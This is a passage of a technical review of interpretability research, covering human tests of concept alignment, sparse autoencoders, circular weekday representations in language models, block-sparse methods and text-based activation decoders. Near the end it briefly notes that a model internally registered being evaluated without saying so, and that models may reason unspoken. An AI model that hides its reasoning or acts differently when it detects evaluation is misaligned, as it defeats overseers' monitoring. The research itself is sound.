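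If reconstruction is perfect and different concept lists always decode to different representations, translation and consistency imply each other. Sparse autoencoders violate the second condition because they have more concepts than dimensions, and in the experiments, achieving one property did not reliably produce the other. On real data, matching distributions alone also failed to match individual inputs, but correct pairs for as little as 1% of the data were enough to recover that match.

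The paper combines measures of translation and consistency into one alignment score and tests it on people. Participants saw images that strongly activate a concept in one model, then chose which of two other sets of images came from the matching concept in a second model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.50 times as high for concepts with high alignment scores as for concepts with low ones, and 2.75 times as high as for models trained without alignment. For example, if people were right 75% of the time for high-scoring concepts, they would be right about 67% of the time for low-scoring concepts and 52% for models trained without alignment.

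So the score tracks something people can see. But it measures agreement between two machines, which could share a concept that no person would name or be able to predict. Choosing between two sets may also let participants answer by elimination, as Colin and colleagues found with the older method. The participants compared single concepts, so the study does not show whether they would recognise a match between two blocks whose variables are mixed differently.

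### Giving people a whole block

None of these studies had participants control a block of blended variables as a unit. The closest is the digit experiment, in which participants set the semi-supervised model's digit variable with a row of buttons and particularly liked being able to choose the number. If we treat the possible digits as a one-hot block, the buttons control the whole block at once, but nothing inside that block was blended. Ross and colleagues suggest tasks over subgroups of variables as a way to cope with large models, but they did not test the idea.

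A direct test would need models that differ only in how they mix the factors. Researchers could build these by hand from a drawing program:

| Model | What it mixes | D1 for the blocks {position} and {size} |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Nothing | Holds |
| Diagonal | Horizontal and vertical position | Holds |
| Twist | Position, by an angle that depends on distance from the centre | Holds |
| Mixed | Horizontal position and size | Fails |

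The most informative comparison is between the diagonal and mixed models. They use the same rotation and have the same ordinary disentanglement score, so if people did better with the diagonal model, the grouping would have helped them. Comparing the diagonal model with the twist would test D2 with D1 held fixed.

People would also have to predict the readings rather than search for them. After practising with some examples, they could see a new picture and mark the pair of readings they expect on a two-dimensional pad, with no feedback until they answer. The new pictures should include positions between and beyond the practised ones, since people handle the two very differently. A control group given uninformative examples would show how well people do by guessing. Half the participants could use two separate sliders instead of the pad, because a diagonal direction that confuses someone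 using sliders may be obvious on a plane.

Such an experiment would need more people than the study by Ross and colleagues, which distinguished extreme cases with 15 people per condition. If the average difference between two models were half its standard deviation across people, about 34 participants who each tried both models would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers should also report individual results, because people with the same training extrapolated very differently in the function-learning experiments.

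## Multi-dimensional concepts in large trained networks

Developers train large language and vision models to predict text or recognise pictures, not to match human concepts, but these networks may still contain blocks that people can name. The best-studied candidate is a block in language models that represents the day of the week. Researchers have to find such blocks without a list of the factors behind the data, and they usually name the blocks after finding them.

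### One direction for each feature

The usual search tool is the sparse autoencoder. It turns a network's activations x into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the equations as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where the W and b terms are learned weights and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on nonzero features. Each feature has one column of W_dec, so it can only add a multiple of one fixed direction.

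This causes trouble when a concept occupies a plane. Suppose a network stores the weekdays as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Four features pointing right, left, up and down could rebuild all seven points, but every day except Monday would need two active features. With seven features, one pointing at each day, every day needs only one active feature. The penalty therefore favours splitting the concept into seven. A person could name each feature, but the list doesn't show that the seven belong together or that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

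Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this kind of splitting in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of sparse autoencoder on its activations and counted the features needed to rebuild concepts such as colour, temperature and year. The count was well above the number of dimensions each concept occupied. For the year concept, some features responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

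### A circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first case, and a one-hot code for dog breeds of the second. A circle is irreducible. For example, if the seven weekdays lie on a circle and are equally common, any two perpendicular coordinates of the circle share at least 1.95 bits of information.

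Irreducibility identifies blocks that cannot be split further, but a person may prefer larger ones. Most people would accept latitude and longitude as one block called "location", and the definition of block alignment included one-hot encoding as an example of a usable block.

The search had three steps:

1. Group the features of a sparse autoencoder whose directions have a high cosine similarity.
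2. Rebuild the network's activations from one group at a time.
3. Plot the result along its main axes of variation, and measure how close it comes to being reducible.

In GPT-2, an older language model, the plots showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around a circle. These three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 for irreducibility. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

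The table gives the coordinates of an ideal weekday circle.

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Neither coordinate rises or falls throughout the week, and the first has the same value on Tuesday and Sunday. Rotating the axes does not help, because the coordinate along any axis rises around half the circle and falls around the other half. After a rotation of 10 degrees, all seven days have different values on the first axis, but their order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. A computer could read the day from that one number, but a person would struggle to guess the next value. The pair of coordinates is much easier to use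 because each day moves the point one-seventh of a turn. The circle is therefore a natural block, even though neither variable satisfies D2 alone.

### Moving the point

Engels and colleagues then tested whether language models use the circle. They gave the models 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
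|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but cannot do the task.

For the other two models, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved the point to another day, set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, and ran the rest of the model. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative value means that the new answer scored higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with the fitted circle and −2.01 with the plane found by the search. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without refitting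 the map, the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.03), but the plane still gave −2.32. This suggests that the plane is more stable across layers than a map fitted to one layer.

These interventions show that the plane contains enough information about the day to change the answer, but not that the model calculates by rotating the point around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

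### Halfway between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also found that phrases like "very early on Monday" moved Monday's point on the circle towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. This suggested that the angle might represent time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues retested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with 22 clock times on each day. The point moved in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it by similar amounts. They also had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the point halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by about a minute. A change of the same size outside the plane, in the direction that distinguished late from early times, moved the prediction 1.1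 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier.

They also moved the point around the circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", mostly moved the point towards the centre of the circle rather than around it to positions between weekdays.

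"Day of the week" is a reasonable name for the block, but "time of the week" is not. Someone who had learned the positions of the seven days and expected midnight on Monday to fall halfway to Tuesday would be wrong. Alignment can still hold for the seven days, since the definition of alignment may cover only part of a range. Weekdays are also an unusually discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

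### How each method chooses its blocks

Grouping features by direction, as Engels and colleagues did, works when the features form a chain. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the directions of neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. A threshold below that links all seven, even though Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. The method can fail if two features at right angles span the plane, because their similarity is zero.

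Bhalla and colleagues instead group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 otherwise, and fit the model

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the remaining dependence between features i and j. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, as features for Monday and Tuesday might. A strong value of either sign puts them in the same group. In a small test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, grouping by Jᵢⱼ separated the concepts, while grouping by similarity of direction did not. Applied to Llama without labels, the method also found a group related to measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. But Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround, because many features contribute to several concepts.

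Another option is to build the blocks into the autoencoder. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, describe each activation as

x = Σ z_g D_g + noise,

where D_g is a small subspace and z_g is a short list of coordinates within it. The autoencoder keeps only the few blocks with the longest z_g and does not penalise the coordinates inside them. A whole colour circle can then switch on as one unit, as *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) notes. On artificial data with known blocks, the average R² for recovering each one was between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when the researchers allowed them 16.

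*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses a similar design with a penalty that discourages unnecessary dimensions. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best solution recovers the subspace of a multi-dimensional feature with a single block. But recovering a subspace does not determine its axes. In the equation above, rotating z_g and applying the inverse rotation to D_g leaves x unchanged, so the coordinates inside a block have no preferred meaning.

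Fel and colleagues laid out the values of one block for SDXL, an image generator, on a grid and generated a picture at each point. Neighbouring regions gave similar pictures, but the axes of the grid were not interpretable. A person might therefore learn which region produces which kind of hat without being able to predict how moving right on the grid would change the picture.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into subspaces instead of selecting parts of it. They start from the idea that a variable can take only one value at a time. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "a". Inside the right subspace, activations should therefore lie along a few lines, close to their neighbours. A subspace that mixes parts of two variables contains many more combinations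 of values, so its activations are farther apart. The method learns a rotation that minimizes the distance between activations and their nearest neighbours in each subspace. It starts with small subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information stays above a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information that GPT-2 is known to use, such as the previous word. They replaced one subspace at a time with its value from another input and measured how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (spread evenly) to 1 (all in one subspace). Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. A drawback for alignment is that the merging rule could put two strongly correlated concepts, like foot length and height, in one block even if a person wants to name them separately.

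The main experiments in these papers tested whether blocks reconstruct activations, match known structure or change a model's output. None of them had people predict a block's readings.

### Single neurons as an alternative

Some researchers now doubt that interpretability needs learned features. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are interpretable and that the field misread the evidence for arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Ordinary improvements to the architecture of an early vision model made 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

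*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls neurons predictable. But its descriptions come from an automated process, so this is not evidence that people can anticipate the readings.

Blocks would still be needed even if individual neurons were easy to interpret. In the vision model InceptionV1, certain neurons each detect curves within a narrow range of orientations. Each neuron is easy to describe, but the concept of orientation is spread across all of them. Fel and colleagues recovered the full range of orientations in one block. About 59% of the block's variation repeats every full turn of the curve, 18% every half turn, and 12% every third of a turn. Each of these patterns occupies its own plane, so a person would have to read two numbers for each, or six in all.

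### A vision-language model scored with DCI

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRACE, a method that describes a picture or video using words from a fixed vocabulary, so its concepts have names from the start instead of being named later. A vision-language model, which represents images and text in the same space, measures how similar the input is to each word. A small network then reduces the weights of irrelevant words, and the remaining weights must reconstruct an approximation of the original representation. Training mainly preserves how similar inputs are to one another and doesn't require an exact copy of each representation.

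Peirone and colleagues had no true factors for their videos, so they adapted DCI to use scenarios such as cooking and sports instead. They predicted the scenario from the word weights with sparse classifiers. The table compares GRACE with SpLiCE, an earlier method that fits the weights separately for each input.

| Measure | SpLiCE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 8.9 | 53.9 |
| Completeness | 18.3 | 93.8 |
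| Scenario prediction (mean average precision) | 86.1 | 73.3 |
| Concepts used by the classifiers | 633 | 28 |

GRACE uses far fewer words for each scenario but predicts the scenario less accurately. Its training included a term based on the same scenario labels, although removing that term lowered disentanglement only to 53.4.

The disentanglement score here is high if each word helps to identify only one scenario, which is not its usual meaning. A word like "table" may help to identify both cooking and board games, which lowers the score even if its weight tracks tables perfectly. Conversely, a "knife" variable that responds to anything in a kitchen could score well. The result shows that GRACE separates scenarios, but not that each weight depends only on the concept it is named after.

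Judging by some of the weights, the names can be misleading. "Tokyo" was the most active word for pictures of rickshaws, and "casio g" was among the most active for oscilloscopes. Peirone and colleagues present these as biases that their method helps expose.

GRACE was also compared with human judgements of whether two videos were similar in aspects such as location or main action. The average rank correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE and 0.52 for the original model. This suggests that the weights as a whole reflect what people notice, but the comparison did not test whether people could predict any individual weight.

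### Checking names without true factors

Without true factors, researchers cannot compute most of the scores for block disentanglement, and they may have no basis for naming a group beyond recognising it. Engels and colleagues recognised three circles among 1,000 groups partly because the calendar is familiar. They could not tell whether other high-scoring groups were meaningless or represented something they had failed to interpret. However, most of these methods use linear maps, which reduces the risk that the map itself created the structure they find.

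Researchers can sometimes control one concept in the input. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects while moving a simulated sun, and found a block in DINOv3 whose strength followed the true brightness for every object. This is much better evidence for a block's name than a collection of typical images. But they found the block by searching for one that varied with the lighting, and they changed only the lighting and the object. Other properties, such as the material or the background, might also affect the block's strength.

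Such control is easier with text. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that ended in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the other six in the same context, which comes close to varying the weekday alone. In the original excerpts, the points for any one weekday were scattered with a typical radius of 0.65, compared with a circle radius of 1 and a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Much of the scatter came from the context, which shifted each excerpt's seven points together. Subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter to 0.23.

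The raw readings depend on the surrounding text as well as the day, so they violate D1. The seven days' positions relative to one another are much more stable. Someone who reads a single point without knowing the shift could name the wrong day, and calculating the shift requires running the other six versions of the sentence.

### Describing activity in text

Another approach translates a network's activity into sentences instead of using fixed variables. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely, towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason was a concern that models may do more of their thinking without putting it into words, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had described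 a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative during training and revealed, for example, that a model represented its situation as an evaluation when its output did not mention one.

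An aligned variable has a fixed relation to a concept, so if only that concept changes, a person knows which variable will change and how. A text description of an activation has no fixed list of variables. It can include a concept that nobody thought to list in advance, which is an advantage over any fixed vocabulary, but it may also leave out a concept that is present. For example, an activation may contain information about the day of the week even if the description doesn't mention it.

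Accurate rebuilding does not guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings either. If the first model always wrote "Tuesday" for Monday and the second always read "Tuesday" as Monday, the rebuilt activation would be just as accurate. Both models start as copies of the language model under study, which makes such a code less likely. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that training does not explicitly reward interpretable or faithful descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, adds that descriptions can contain false claims and can depend on which layer the researcher examines.

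Researchers could apply a version of D1 to such descriptions by changing one word in a prompt and checking whether only the corresponding part of the description changes. D2 is harder to apply because, although a person can read a description immediately, they would have to predict the description of a new input, and many differently worded sentences could count as correct.
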